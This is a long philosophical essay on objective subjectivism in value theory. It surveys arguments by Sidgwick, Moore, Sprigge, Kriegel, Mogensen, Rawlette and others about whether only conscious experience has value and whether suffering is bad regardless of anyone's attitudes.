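# Objective subjectivism about value: value only in conscious experience, and happiness objectively better than suffering

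## What the position claims and the distinctions it needs

Objective subjectivism is a view in value theory, the part of philosophy that deals with what is good and bad, and why. It combines two claims. The first is that only conscious states are good or bad in themselves. "Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious: there is something it is like to be in the state, as there is something it is like to taste salt. The second is that some of these states are better than others, and in particular that happiness is better than suffering, whatever anyone believes, wants or approves of.

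When someone has a toothache, the bad thing, on this view, is the aching as the patient feels it. The decay in the tooth is bad only because of what it leads to, and a cavity that never troubled anyone would not matter at all. The aching is bad whether or not anyone disapproves of it. If the patient sincerely believed his sect's teaching that pain is a blessing, the aching would still be bad. It might be worth having on balance, since it may send him to the dentist before the infection spreads. Philosophers call the value a thing has in itself intrinsic value, and the value it has for what it leads to instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* illustrates the distinction with money, which is good for the houses and televisions it buys, which are good for something further, until the chain reaches something good in itself. Objective subjectivists hold that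 every such chain ends in an experience.

### Why the name is not a contradiction

In ordinary talk, "that's subjective" means that something is a matter of opinion, so nobody can be wrong about it. Few people really believe this about ethics. 1000-Word Philosophy's *That's Subjective* (2025) gives the example of school shooters who sincerely think they did nothing wrong; almost nobody concludes that their sincerity makes them right. If "subjectivism" had to mean that nobody can be wrong about value, "objective subjectivism" would be a contradiction.

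In the position's name, "subjective" describes the bearers of value and "objective" describes its source. The bearers are experiences, which are subjective in that each one is some subject's experience. The source of value is whatever makes a bearer good or bad, which could be the bearer's own nature or someone's attitude towards it. Objective subjectivists think that an experience is good or bad solely because of its own nature.

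Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, explains how the two matters come apart. He separates the features in virtue of which a thing is valuable from whatever constitutes its value, and he borrows an illustration from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. In a game of chess, a white rook on a1 may take the black queen on a7 because no piece stands between them. The permissibility of the capture depends on the position. But no position would permit anything without the social convention that keeps the rules of chess in force, and the convention is not a feature of the position. A subjectivist, as Rønnow-Rasmussen uses the word, thinks that people's attitudes stand to value as the convention stands to the capture. The toothache may be bad in virtue of how it throbs, yet the throbbing counts against it only because somebody disfavours it for its own sake. An objectivist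 thinks that the throbbing needs no such backing. (Rønnow-Rasmussen himself keeps the word "source" for the features, so his usage differs from the one above.)

A subjectivist and an objectivist can therefore agree about everything that is good or bad, and locating all value in subjective states does not by itself make someone a subjectivist. Rønnow-Rasmussen warns against assuming that it does. In his terms, objective subjectivism is a form of objectivism in which only conscious experiences bear value.

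Sharon Hewitt (2008, now publishing as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette) draws a similar distinction in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, where she defends a version of the position. Philosophers often define moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, by saying that such facts do not depend on minds. Hewitt finds this misleading because, on her view, moral facts depend heavily on whether anyone is in pleasure or pain, which are states of mind. They do not depend on anyone's judgement, and she uses "judgement" broadly enough to include attitudes that show only in a person's dispositions or behaviour. She notes that Russ Shafer-Landau calls this independence from judgement "stance-independence", a term he credits to Ron Milo. His term is more convenient because it plainly covers wanting and approving as well as believing.

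According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, a diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be wrong about that, but it is worth $1,000 only because of what people think, and it would be worth more if they all thought so. That the patient has a toothache is clearly a fact of the first kind, and an employer who believes he is faking is mistaken. The dispute is over whether the *badness* of the toothache is like the carbon or like the price. The fact that suffering is real does not establish that its badness is objective, though people easily move from one claim to the other. Hewitt tries to supply the missing argument by claiming that the badness is itself part of how a bad experience feels. But if the badness is like the carbon, everyone could be wrong about it, so an objective ranking of experiences need not be one that anyone can discern.

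Asking whether agony would still be bad if everyone approved of it does not separate objectivists from the rest, because some non-objectivists can also answer yes. Hewitt discusses Simon Blackburn, who holds that people project their attitudes on to the world but still affirms that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. On Blackburn's account, affirming this expresses another attitude, a negative one towards people who would kick dogs if opinion allowed. Rønnow-Rasmussen reaches much the same conclusion by arguing that a person's present preferences can range over all possible situations, including those in which she would have lost them. Whatever she values now therefore keeps its value in all those situations, judged by her present preferences.

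The difference therefore has to lie in the explanation. Jennifer Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, describes this in terms of what "grounds" a fact about value. If vanilla ice cream is good for someone only because she likes it, then her liking is the ground. Hawkins also points out that an attitude can be part of a good thing without being its ground. Friendship includes caring about one's friend, yet a theorist can hold that friendship is good whether or not anyone favours it. The same may well be true of experiences, many of which seem to have likes and dislikes built into them. This makes it much harder to separate a toothache from our attitude to it than to separate a diamond from our attitude to it.

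### Four positions on two questions

The question about bearers and the question about source each have two broad answers, which gives four positions.

| | The ranking is stance-independent | The ranking rests on someone's attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **Only experiences bear value** | Objective subjectivism | A subjectivist who happens to care only about experience |
| **Other things bear value too** | Objective list theory | Preference satisfaction theory |

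Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Jason Raibley, in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, includes knowledge, friendship, love, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty among the usual entries. In its survey of theories of well-being, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the standard complaints: it is unclear what belongs on the list, who should decide, and whether anyone may disregard a person's preferences as misguided when they fail to match it. The last complaint also applies to objective subjectivists, because even with a shorter list they must tell some people that what they want is not good for them.

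According to preference satisfaction theorists, a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled, either the ones she has or the ones she would have if she were better informed. A father who wants his estranged daughter to prosper gets what he wants if she prospers, even if he never hears of it, so value can depend on events apart from anyone's experience of them. The more common version of the theory, which Hawkins describes, belongs in the right-hand column because it holds that desire confers value on its object. But as Rønnow-Rasmussen observes, "only preference satisfaction is intrinsically valuable" is a claim about where value lies, and an objectivist who asserted it would belong in the left-hand column.

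People tend to overlook the top right-hand cell. Suppose a woman wants nothing for its own sake except that people and animals feel well. She would treat the toothache just as an objective subjectivist would, and the two might never disagree in practice. They differ in how they can criticize a sadist who wants other people to have more toothaches. The objective subjectivist thinks he is mistaken about value. The woman also opposes him, but if she calls him mistaken, she is applying a standard that comes from her own attitudes, which he does not share.

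Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and displeasure the only intrinsic bad. It belongs in the top row, but philosophers disagree about the column. David Brink once proposed that a theory is subjective if it makes a valuable life consist in, or depend importantly on, the person's psychological states. Hawkins objects that this groups classical hedonists with desire theorists, although classical hedonists think that pleasure and pain have their value apart from the attitudes of the person who feels them. Raibley objects that it would also count as subjective a theory on which knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are the only goods, since both are psychological states, even though such a theory is not characteristically subjective. The classification of hedonism depends largely on what pleasure is. Raibley notes that Fred Feldman builds his hedonism out of episodes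 in which someone enjoys some state of affairs, which looks like a theory based on attitudes, whereas Roger Crisp treats pleasure as a kind of experience that is good for people whether or not they desire it.

Classical realist hedonism, such as Hewitt's, is thus one version of objective subjectivism. She adds much that the position does not require, above all the utilitarian conclusion that people ought to bring about the greatest total balance of good over bad experience. Someone could accept both claims about value and reject that conclusion.

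Another version recognizes several experiential goods. Its defender might say that the experiences of understanding a proof and of feeling tenderness are good in themselves, and that not all of their value comes from their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are to the person having them. The defender could draw on some ideas in Joshua Shepherd's book on consciousness and moral status, where he gives weight to the complex overall shape of a valuable experience as well as its affect and valence. This pluralism is easy to confuse with an objective list theory, but a list theorist values the friendship itself, while the pluralist values the experience of having a friend, which would be just as good if the friend were a flawless impostor.

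Pluralism makes the value of experiences harder to compare. Hedonists can hope for a single scale from the worst suffering to the greatest happiness, while pluralists have to rank an hour of painful insight against an hour of dull contentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it makes little sense to ask whether pleasure or knowledge is better without specifying how much of each. The same presumably holds for two kinds of experience, and there is no agreed unit for either.

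### Good for someone and good, period

Calling the toothache bad can mean that it is bad *for the patient*, in that it makes his life go worse. This is a claim about welfare, also known as well-being or prudential value. Calling it bad can also mean that it is bad, period, so that the world is worse because the toothache exists. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. One proposal is that what is good, period, is the sum of what is good for each individual. The *Value Theory* entry points out that this proposal needs care, because people also call things good or bad for a tan line, and nobody wants to include those in the sum. Philippa Foot suggested that apparent talk of what is good, period, is shorthand for talk of what is good for some unmentioned person. G. E. Moore, by contrast, struggled to make sense of "good for".

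The distinction matters here because a person can accept the position about welfare and reject it about the world. She might think that only better experience makes a life go better, and also that an unspoiled canyon is good even though it is good for nobody. She is a hedonist about welfare but denies that only experiences have value in themselves. Objective subjectivism in its full form denies that the canyon has value in itself, so arguments about what makes a life go well can support only part of it. Hewitt recognizes that a further step is needed, and argues that the felt badness of one person's pain gives others a reason to prevent it, because it would be arbitrary to heed some subjects' experiences and ignore others'.

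### A rare label for an old view

The label "objective subjectivism" is rare and does not seem to have a founding text, but the view is old. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that the ultimate good is desirable consciousness. Today the idea usually appears as a form of hedonism or as a "mental state theory" of value. Rawlette (2016), in *The feeling of value*, the book version of her dissertation, calls it "moral realism grounded in phenomenal consciousness". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the names "experientialism" and "phenomenal hedonism" while arguing against the thesis that only conscious beings can have well-being. Part of its argument is a challenge to explain why, if pleasure is not the only good, a being would need consciousness to benefit from other goods, such as the satisfaction of its desires. An objective subjectivist can easily reply that there are no goods outside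 experience. That reply is not available to people who also count things like desire satisfaction as goods.

Two similar-sounding terms mean something else. Rønnow-Rasmussen coined "Suobjectivism" for views on which attitudes do not constitute value but value may still vary with a first-person or third-person perspective. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls morality "subjectively objective", meaning that "right" refers to a fixed standard which human minds happen to embody. That standard can favour many things besides experience.

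### What the eight cases test

The claim that only conscious experience has value can be about what is good without qualification or about what is good for a person. A beautiful world that nobody ever sees tests the first version, and a life spent inside a perfect simulation tests the second. Two other cases test the claim that happiness is better than suffering whatever anyone's attitude toward them. A person's agony seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. But some patients report pain that they do not mind, and their reports suggest that the badness might lie in the dislike rather than in the feeling.

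The case contrasting a contented oyster with an unfeeling thinker bears on which features of experience matter, and so on the choice between hedonism and the pluralist version. The cases after it raise more difficulty about whether anyone can find an objective ranking than about whether one exists. Laboratory subjects sometimes choose to repeat the longer of two painful episodes because it ended more mildly, which casts doubt on how reliably memory and choice show which experience was worse. Weighing one torment against many pleasures tests whether happiness and suffering lie on a common scale. The proposal to give a machine good experience as its goal tests both of the position's claims, because an engineer would have to specify which states count and how to rank them.

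## A beautiful world with no one in it: can there be value without experience?

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the lasting things that people call good. Apart from human qualities, he found nothing that seemed good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He did not object to the common practice of calling landscapes good because they are beautiful, but he thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at making nature beautiful if no human being could ever contemplate the result.

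G. E. Moore (1903), in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, denied that value requires experience. He asked readers to imagine two worlds in which nobody has ever lived or ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth with nothing to redeem it. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that anyone able to produce one of the two would do well to produce the beautiful one. He admitted that the case was extreme, and said that any real choice would also affect conscious beings and that some of those effects would matter more than mere beauty.

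Sidgwick and Moore asked slightly different questions. Sidgwick asked whether unseen beauty is worth aiming at, and one could answer no while still giving it some tiny value, too small to justify the effort. Moore's choice between worlds takes no effort, so even the faintest preference matters. If it is right to prefer the beautiful world for its own sake, that is a counterexample to objective subjectivism, provided neither world contains animals that could enjoy or dislike it.

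It is hard to know how far to trust the preference. A reader who pictures the heap of filth is disgusted by it, even though Moore stipulates that nobody is there to see it. T. L. S. Sprigge, in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, suggests that Moore was confused about what he was conceiving and had imagined a beautiful world together with a mind enjoying it. This doesn't refute Moore, who could reply that the picture is only an aid to judging the world itself. We can picture a forest only as it would look from somewhere, but we can still believe that a forest exists when nobody sees it. However, Sprigge's explanation would account for the preference even if unseen beauty were worthless, so the preference is only weak evidence that unseen beauty has value.

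### What Moore conceded in 1912

Moore himself later seems to have given up the point. In *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he writes that apparently nothing can be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing can be bad in itself unless it contains some feeling. If so, the beautiful world is not good, the heap is not bad, and neither is better than the other. He doesn't mention the two worlds, though, and his note on further reading describes *Principia Ethica* as presenting the same general view in a different form, so perhaps he didn't regard this as much of a change. Even in 1903 he thought that beautiful objects had little or no value on their own, and in *The Ideal*, the final chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he called certain states of consciousness by far the most valuable things we know or can imagine.

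He came to accept a weak claim, that nothing is good or bad in itself unless it involves consciousness. Objective subjectivists need a stronger claim, that conscious states are the *only* things good or bad in themselves. Someone who accepts only the weak claim can say that when a visitor delights in a painting, the painting is part of what is good.

One way to derive the strong claim from the weak one is to assume that values simply add up. Let A be the visitor's delight, B the painting, and V(X) the value of X. By the weak claim, the painting is worth nothing without anyone's experience of it, so V(B) = 0. On the assumption that values add up, V(A + B) = V(A) + V(B) = V(A), so all the value is in the delight.

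Moore considers this argument with pleasure in place of A, and he thinks it has misled many people into hedonism. He denies that the values of A and B must simply add up. When A and B exist together, they also stand in some relation to each other, so the whole need not exceed A in value by exactly what B would be worth alone. He calls such wholes organic unities. He can therefore hold that consciousness is necessary to every good without holding that it contains all the goodness. He is also unsure whether every good must include some pleasure, and he doubts that anything as simple as pleasure by itself could be any good at all.

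### Sprigge's direct argument

Sprigge argues, without relying on addition, that if objective goodness exists, it must be "magnetic" for the will, meaning that believing something would have it must of itself tend to make a person want that thing. He thinks pleasure and pain affect the will in this way, unlike most properties. One can believe that a rock would be igneous and not care. He finds it absurd that a species could feel and foresee both pleasure and pain, yet steer towards pain and away from pleasure. He doesn't think it is true by definition that animals avoid pain, because pain has a quality of its own, which people half forget when they have been well for a long time and recognize at once when it returns. Other people's pain moves us less because we only half believe in it.

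This makes pleasure a kind of intrinsic good. To show that it is the only kind, Sprigge uses David Hume's principle that every idea derives from some impression, and says that the idea of goodness derives from pleasure. We then think of goodness as belonging to things that nobody experiences, much as we think of colours as belonging to things in the dark, which he says is always an illusion.

He calls the result "an objective fact … about a subjective state", which summarizes objective subjectivism well. The difficulty is in moving from the claim that felt goodness is one kind of good to the claim that it is the only kind. Sprigge describes someone who hates the thought of a new road through beautiful countryside and tries to stop it. The painfulness of the thought moves her to act, but she wants to prevent the road, not anyone's pain. So things outside experience can attract or repel us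 in something like the required way. Sprigge has to say that she is mistaken about where the badness lies, and his evidence is that whenever he tries to think of unfelt goodness, he ends up thinking of something suffused with pleasure. Moore, in 1903, would have reported otherwise, and I doubt that introspection can settle the disagreement.

Sprigge also mentions a hi-fi left playing lovely music in an empty room. He says few people will believe that the music has any value in itself. That seems right, but it supports only the weak claim. The example doesn't settle whether, once somebody comes in and listens, the value is entirely in her hearing or partly in the music.

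He admits that his theory appears to imply that nature has no value except in what animals feel. His answer is panpsychism, the view that physical processes are, in their inner nature, streams of experience. If so, an uninhabited mountain range may contain a lot of value, though we know almost nothing about that value, and it is not what hikers admire. Panpsychism would also make Moore's two worlds impossible, since any world with rocks in it would contain experience. Objective subjectivists who aren't panpsychists can't give this answer.

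### What would be good for a zombie

The unseen worlds and the unheard music concern what is good, whether or not it is good for anyone. Philosophers use zombies to ask whether anything can be good *for* someone who has no conscious experience. A zombie behaves and functions exactly as a human does, but there is nothing it is like to be one.

In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Uriah Kriegel imagines God announcing that in 24 hours you will irreversibly become a zombie. As compensation, you will live for 900 years, grow rich and achieve many of your goals. If you care only about your own wellbeing, you will probably feel cheated. The devil then threatens to kill you a week or two into your zombie life and put a perfect replica in your place. Kriegel predicts that you won't care. A zombie that exercises does fare better than one that lives on fast food, but he thinks it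 does so only in the way that a clean corkscrew fares better than a rusty one.

He treats the intuition that a zombie's life is neither good nor bad for the zombie as something to explain, not as proof, and finds that every explanation has serious drawbacks.

The simplest explanation is that only experiences make a life good or bad for the person living it. This is the strong claim applied to welfare. It implies what James Griffin called the experience requirement, that nothing affects someone's wellbeing unless it makes a difference to her experience. Hedonists can give this explanation, but Kriegel challenges them with another thought experiment. God tells you that the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, with some joy and no torment, and offers to make you a zombie immediately instead. A hedonist has to recommend accepting, because zero value is better than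 slightly negative value. Kriegel would decline. A hedonist could attribute his reluctance to an instinctive fear of death, though most of us would share his reluctance.

Someone who thinks neutral experiences also have value can explain the refusal, since the smells, memories and flashes of insight make up for the unpleasantness. But suppose each year of such experience adds some fixed amount *v*. Then *n* years add *nv*, and for a large enough *n* this is more than 900 years of bliss could be worth. An immortal who felt neither pleasure nor pain would end up better off than anyone who lived blissfully and died. Kriegel would take the bliss without hesitation. The total could have a ceiling if later years counted for less (*v* + *v*/2 + *v*/4 + … never exceeds 2*v*), but it is hard to say why they should. Boredom can't be the reason, because boredom is unpleasant and this immortal never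 feels it. Both versions of the view also make real love worth no more to a person than a perfect illusion of it, which is the objection behind the experience machine thought experiment.

Two other explanations let things besides experiences contribute to wellbeing, but only when someone experiences them. One uses Moore's organic unities. Suppose Shakespeare's enjoyment is worth 10 units to him by itself and *Troilus and Cressida* is worth 0 by itself, but his enjoyment of writing the play is worth 18. A salesman who enjoys composing spam just as much gets only 10. The extra 8 units can't come from the relation between enjoyment and object, because that relation is the same for both men. Kriegel finds it mysterious that they seem to come from the play, when the play's own value to Shakespeare is supposed to stay at 0.

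The other explanation is that the object's own value changes. A sculpture that nobody sees is worth 0 to everyone. When someone delights in it, it becomes worth 8 to her, in addition to the 10 for her delight. Kriegel says that the experience "unlocks" the sculpture's value rather than conferring it, because if delight conferred the value, equal delight in a worse sculpture would confer just as much. He then has to explain how something can have value that is not yet unlocked.

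One might say nothing about what makes a life good, and hold simply that only conscious beings can have good or bad lives. This would explain a difference that Kriegel illustrates with a "mombie", a person with a turbulent inner life whose good and bad experiences exactly cancel out. The mombie's wellbeing is zero, whereas a zombie seems to have no level of wellbeing at all. But Kriegel doubts that this explanation is independent of an account of what makes a life good. If pleasure is what makes lives good, for example, then the beings that can have good or bad lives are presumably those that can feel pleasure.

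The remaining option is to deny the intuition. Roger Crisp suggested to Kriegel that riches may be too dull a bribe, and that becoming a zombie who would write better plays than Shakespeare's is more tempting. Gwen Bradford told Kriegel that she would much rather become a zombie who finishes her projects than die. Kriegel agrees that these offers have some appeal, but he thinks the appeal comes from the plays and the finished projects, which would be just as good if God or a colleague finished them instead. He tentatively prefers the view that experience unlocks value, which means giving up the strong claim and keeping the weak one.

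### The case against requiring consciousness

Many philosophers of welfare are drawn to three claims that cannot all be true:

- Only conscious beings have lives that go well or badly.
- Some of the things that make a life go well, such as knowledge or getting what one wants, don't require consciousness.
- If a being can have even one of the things that make lives go well, then its life can go well or badly.

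Willem van der Deijl uses this tension to argue for the experience requirement. His "sentience argument" (2021) is that a theory of what is good for a being should fit with a theory of which beings anything can be good for. If things can be good only for sentient beings, those capable of experience, the natural explanation is that all the goods are experiential. Anyone who thinks some goods are not experiential must explain why a zombie that has them is no better off. This is a fair demand, but Kriegel's view also meets it. If knowledge is good for a person only when she consciously appreciates it, a zombie does not benefit from it, even though the knowledge is not itself an experience.

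Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini start from the same demand for fit but reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI Wellbeing* they note that most philosophers think some goods lie outside experience, and that the usual accounts of knowledge and desire don't require consciousness. They conclude that an unconscious being can have wellbeing, and think some AI agents built on language models may be examples. Someone could still object that consciousness is a precondition for wellbeing, so the zombie's knowledge and satisfied desires do nothing for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give three arguments against this objection.

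Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with scientific and philosophical theories of consciousness. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents it in a further state; on global workspace theories, it is conscious when its content is broadcast to many cognitive systems. They ask why a creature should need representations of its own desires before it can benefit from satisfying them, and why the wiring between its cognitive modules should matter. But almost anything important looks unimportant in a description that leaves out how it feels. Pain doesn't sound bad either when it is described only as the firing of certain nerve cells. If feeling is a kind of broadcasting, then that broadcasting matters because feeling does. If it still seems not to matter, that may be a reason to doubt that feeling is broadcasting. If consciousness consists of basic properties that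 nothing else explains, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini fall back on their earlier challenge, which troubles only people who recognize goods outside experience.

Their second argument is a chain of cases. The first is a zombie whose desires are satisfied and whose projects succeed. The second is the same being with a single unchanging experience of a uniform white visual field. If its successes didn't benefit it before, they surely don't benefit it now. In the third case, constant mild pleasure replaces the white field, and the successes still seem to matter no more than they did. So adding consciousness to a life does not make everything else in it start to matter.

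I think this is a good argument against the admission ticket. It would be bizarre if experiencing a patch of white could turn 900 years of achievement from worthless to splendid. But an objective subjectivist can agree with every step. On her view, the white field adds little or nothing, the mild pleasure adds its own value, and the achievements remain worthless throughout. Kriegel can agree too, because a white field is not an experience of one's achievements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that whatever consciousness adds must be connected to the particular goods, which both of these opponents believe. It also wouldn't matter if no single small step in a longer chain seemed decisive, because a full human life contains an enormous amount of experience that the white field lacks.

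The last argument is about someone who falls into an unconscious sleep, has her desires satisfied meanwhile, and naturally says on waking that her life has improved. If she is right, wellbeing can change while a person is unconscious. Andrew Lee replies that a being needs only the *capacity* for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a creature might have this capacity and never use it, so Lee would have to accept that some lives without any experience can go well or badly. That seems a serious problem for Lee. An objective subjectivist can deal with the sleeper more easily. If a woman's candidate wins an election overnight, the win may be good for her because of the pleasure she will feel in the morning and whatever follows from the result. To test whether it was good for her in itself, suppose that she dies before waking. Preference satisfaction theorists will say that it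 was and objective subjectivists that it wasn't, and what the sleeper naturally says on waking doesn't support either view over the other.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that if the point of talking about wellbeing is to help beings with conflicting goals live together, then feelings may be irrelevant, because one can bargain and cooperate with a zombie as well as with anyone else. They recognize that this will persuade only people who already connect ethics closely with social cohesion. It also seems to me a better reason for *treating* zombies as if things could be good for them than for believing that things can be.

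### Respect for someone who cannot be harmed

A being might matter morally even if nothing is good or bad for it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) imagines Artemis, who could be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what she ought to do, judges reasonably well and acts on her judgements, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. But she has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. Mogensen thinks something can be good for someone only if she has some feeling about it. Artemis has no feelings about anything, so on his view nothing can benefit or harm her.

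Mogensen argues that people can still wrong Artemis, because some of what we owe to each other has little to do with welfare. It is wrong to slip small amounts of meat into a vegan housemate's stew for the sake of her health, and equally wrong whether she avoids meat for ethical reasons or for her own good. We owe the housemate respect for her authority over her own life, and Artemis has that authority too. Mogensen also asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry. He finds the idea monstrous, and thinks their autonomy, meaning their capacity for rational self-government, best explains why.

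Objective subjectivists who aren't utilitarians can accept duties of respect that don't consist in producing good experiences. They are then in the slightly awkward position of saying that killing Artemis would wrong her even if nothing bad in itself resulted. If Artemis is conscious, pluralists can also say that killing her would destroy valuable experiences of thinking and understanding. Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone can explain why killing her would be wrong, and imagines a sea creature whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. But pluralists need not value that tone as highly as Artemis's thoughts. They will find it harder to answer his observation that killing a person seems about equally wrong whether the victim has a lot of good life left or very little.

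Mogensen leaves open the separate question of whether Artemis could be a zombie. He is inclined to think that perceptions justify beliefs partly through what it is like to have them, in which case a zombie would not be rational in the way autonomy requires. But he worries that if autonomy is possible without consciousness, respecting only conscious agents would be a kind of prejudice.

### Necessary, or all there is?

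Bradford's argument, which Kriegel reports as a difficulty for his own view, comes closest to turning the weak claim into the strong one. If experience can unlock value in sculptures but not in bottle tops, the two must already differ in some way that matters to value, even when no one is experiencing them. Why, then, wouldn't a zombie with a house full of sculptures have a better life than one with a house full of bottle tops? Someone who is sure that it wouldn't may conclude that the sculptures never had any value to unlock.

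I don't think she has to. Salt dissolves in water and sand doesn't, and this is a real difference between them even when both are dry, though dry salt isn't dissolved at all. Likewise, a sculpture in the cellar could be good for no one and still be the sort of thing that becomes good for a person when she appreciates it. But Kriegel still needs a reason to say that the *sculpture* becomes good for her, when one could say more simply that seeing it is a better experience than seeing a bottle top.

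The weak claim therefore looks fairly secure for welfare, at least to anyone unmoved by the devil's threat. It is less secure for value in general, where it rests on Sidgwick's remark, Moore's hedged agreement and Sprigge's introspection. The zombie case doesn't support it there, because a zombie's plays might be good even if its life is not good for it. The strong claim needs further support. Even for welfare alone, its defenders must show that two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good for the people who live them. Comparing a person with a zombie can't show that, because those two lives don't feel alike.

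## A person in agony: is suffering bad whatever anyone thinks?

A woman with a kidney stone is lying on her bathroom floor, waiting for an ambulance. The pain comes in waves, and at the height of each one she thinks, "This is bad." Objective subjectivists hold that her thought is true, and that it would still be true if everyone, including her, believed the opposite.

She might mean any of three things. The first is that the pain feels bad, which hardly anyone would dispute. The second is that she has a reason to get rid of it, and would have one even if she somehow didn't care. The third is that the pain is simply bad, so that the ambulance driver and a stranger in another country also have some reason to want it to stop. Objective subjectivism in its full form requires the third claim. Its defenders usually start from the first and try to argue from it to the other two.

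### Why begin with pain?

Stuart Rachels argues in *Hedonic Value* (1998) that without the evidence of pain, the sensible conclusion would be nihilism, the view that nobody has any reason to do anything beyond the motives people happen to have. Scientists can explain and predict physical events without using evaluative concepts. Rachels quotes Sidgwick, who could not conceive of making particles of matter move one way rather than another as an ultimate goal. Saying that reasons are in people's heads doesn't help, since heads are also full of cells and chemicals.

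Rachels rejects Derek Parfit's quick answer to the nihilist. Parfit supposes that a falling rock will kill him unless he moves, and that he wants above all to survive. He thinks it undeniable that he has a reason to move. Rachels replies that the only undeniable facts are that Parfit's own values favour moving and that he will jump if he sees the rock. These are facts about Parfit's psychology, and a nihilist can accept them.

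Christine Korsgaard asks why anyone who admits reasons for belief should refuse to admit reasons for action. Moral realists still use this comparison. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and it seems more reasonable to expect the next one to be green than blue, whatever anyone's attitude. Realists suggest that if there are facts about what it is reasonable to believe, there may also be facts about what it is reasonable to want. Antirealists tend to answer that the aim of belief is to get the world right, and that "reasonable" only means "likely to serve that aim". Realists then ask why anyone ought to have that aim. Rachels objects that evidence for a conclusion bears on whether the conclusion is true, not on what anyone ought to do, unless true belief is already worth having. Even if the realists win this exchange, they have shown only that there can be reasons to act, not that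 the woman's pain provides one.

### Badness as a quality of the pain

Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, tries to show that it does. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The woman's experience has a quality that nobody could describe accurately without calling it bad.
2. People get their concept of intrinsic badness from experiences with this quality, and being intrinsically bad simply *is* having it.
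3. So when the woman judges that her pain is intrinsically bad, she reports a quality that it has.
4. Whether the pain has this quality does not depend on what she or anyone else thinks about it.
5. So her judgement is objectively true.

To support the opening claim, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing all the qualities found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" or "positive" and "bad" or "negative". In her dissertation, written as Hewitt, Rawlette calls these normative qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and "normative" means having to do with what ought to be. David Hume held that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Rawlette thinks no derivation is needed here, because the same quality is both an "is" and an "ought".

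The claim about the concept is more ambitious. A creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue some things and avoid others, but according to Rawlette, it would have no idea what it would mean for something to *justify* doing so.

Rawlette accepts some uncomfortable consequences of this view. People often judge a situation morally by how imagining it makes them feel, but on her view only the feelings in the situation itself count. If a sadist delights in the thought of the woman on her floor, the pain is no less bad. His delight is even good in itself, and exactly as good as the delight of someone nursing an injured bird if the two feel equally good. Rawlette condemns the disposition to enjoy such things because of the enormous harm it does.

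### Three arguments without the definition

Thomas Nagel, one of Rawlette's teachers, reaches a similar conclusion without defining badness as a feeling. In a passage that Rachels quotes, Nagel says that a severe headache seems to him bad and not merely unpleasant, and that he thinks he has a reason to get rid of it. He finds it "barely conceivable that this might be an illusion", and suggests that the simplest explanation of his impression may be that headaches really are bad.

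Nagel therefore needs a premise about explanation that Rawlette can do without. Korsgaard offers a rival explanation. She thinks that someone who says he is in pain is announcing a very strong impulse to change his condition, and is not describing a condition that gives him a reason to change it. If so, the impulse could make a headache seem bad whether or not it was. (Much depends here on whether unpleasantness is a feeling or an attitude to a feeling, which patients who don't mind their pain may help to decide.)

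Rachels treats the pain itself as the evidence that it is bad. The woman can't share this evidence with the ambulance driver the way someone who reads in the newspaper that a comedian has died can show a friend the article. Even if the driver could look inside her head and see the pain, it wouldn't be present to him in the way that makes its badness evident. She is the only competent judge of it. A baby with the same pain would have the same evidence but couldn't recognize it as such.

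Korsgaard thinks that philosophers who write like this are only expressing confidence. Rachels agrees that severe pain makes him confident, but he thinks the confidence is appropriate and invites readers to consult their own worst pains. He adds the premise that this evidence outweighs the case for nihilism. Even with that premise, the argument shows only that severe pain is bad in some way. He extends the conclusion to milder discomforts, and to pleasures, partly by analogy. He thinks that a picture of the world that includes one bad experience can include other good and bad experiences without further difficulty.

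Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from how often people's other moral beliefs are wrong. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. People have disagreed just as deeply about slavery, sex and revenge. At least one side of every moral disagreement is wrong, so a great many moral beliefs must be false. Sinhababu concludes that we should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable process, much as someone would drop a belief after learning that it came entirely from wishful thinking.

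The only process he trusts for learning what is good is phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what one's experience is like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. In the same way, he says, someone feeling pleasure can notice that it is good, and someone in sudden pain can notice that things have got worse. When he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something that tastes pleasant, considers the experience, and is convinced again.

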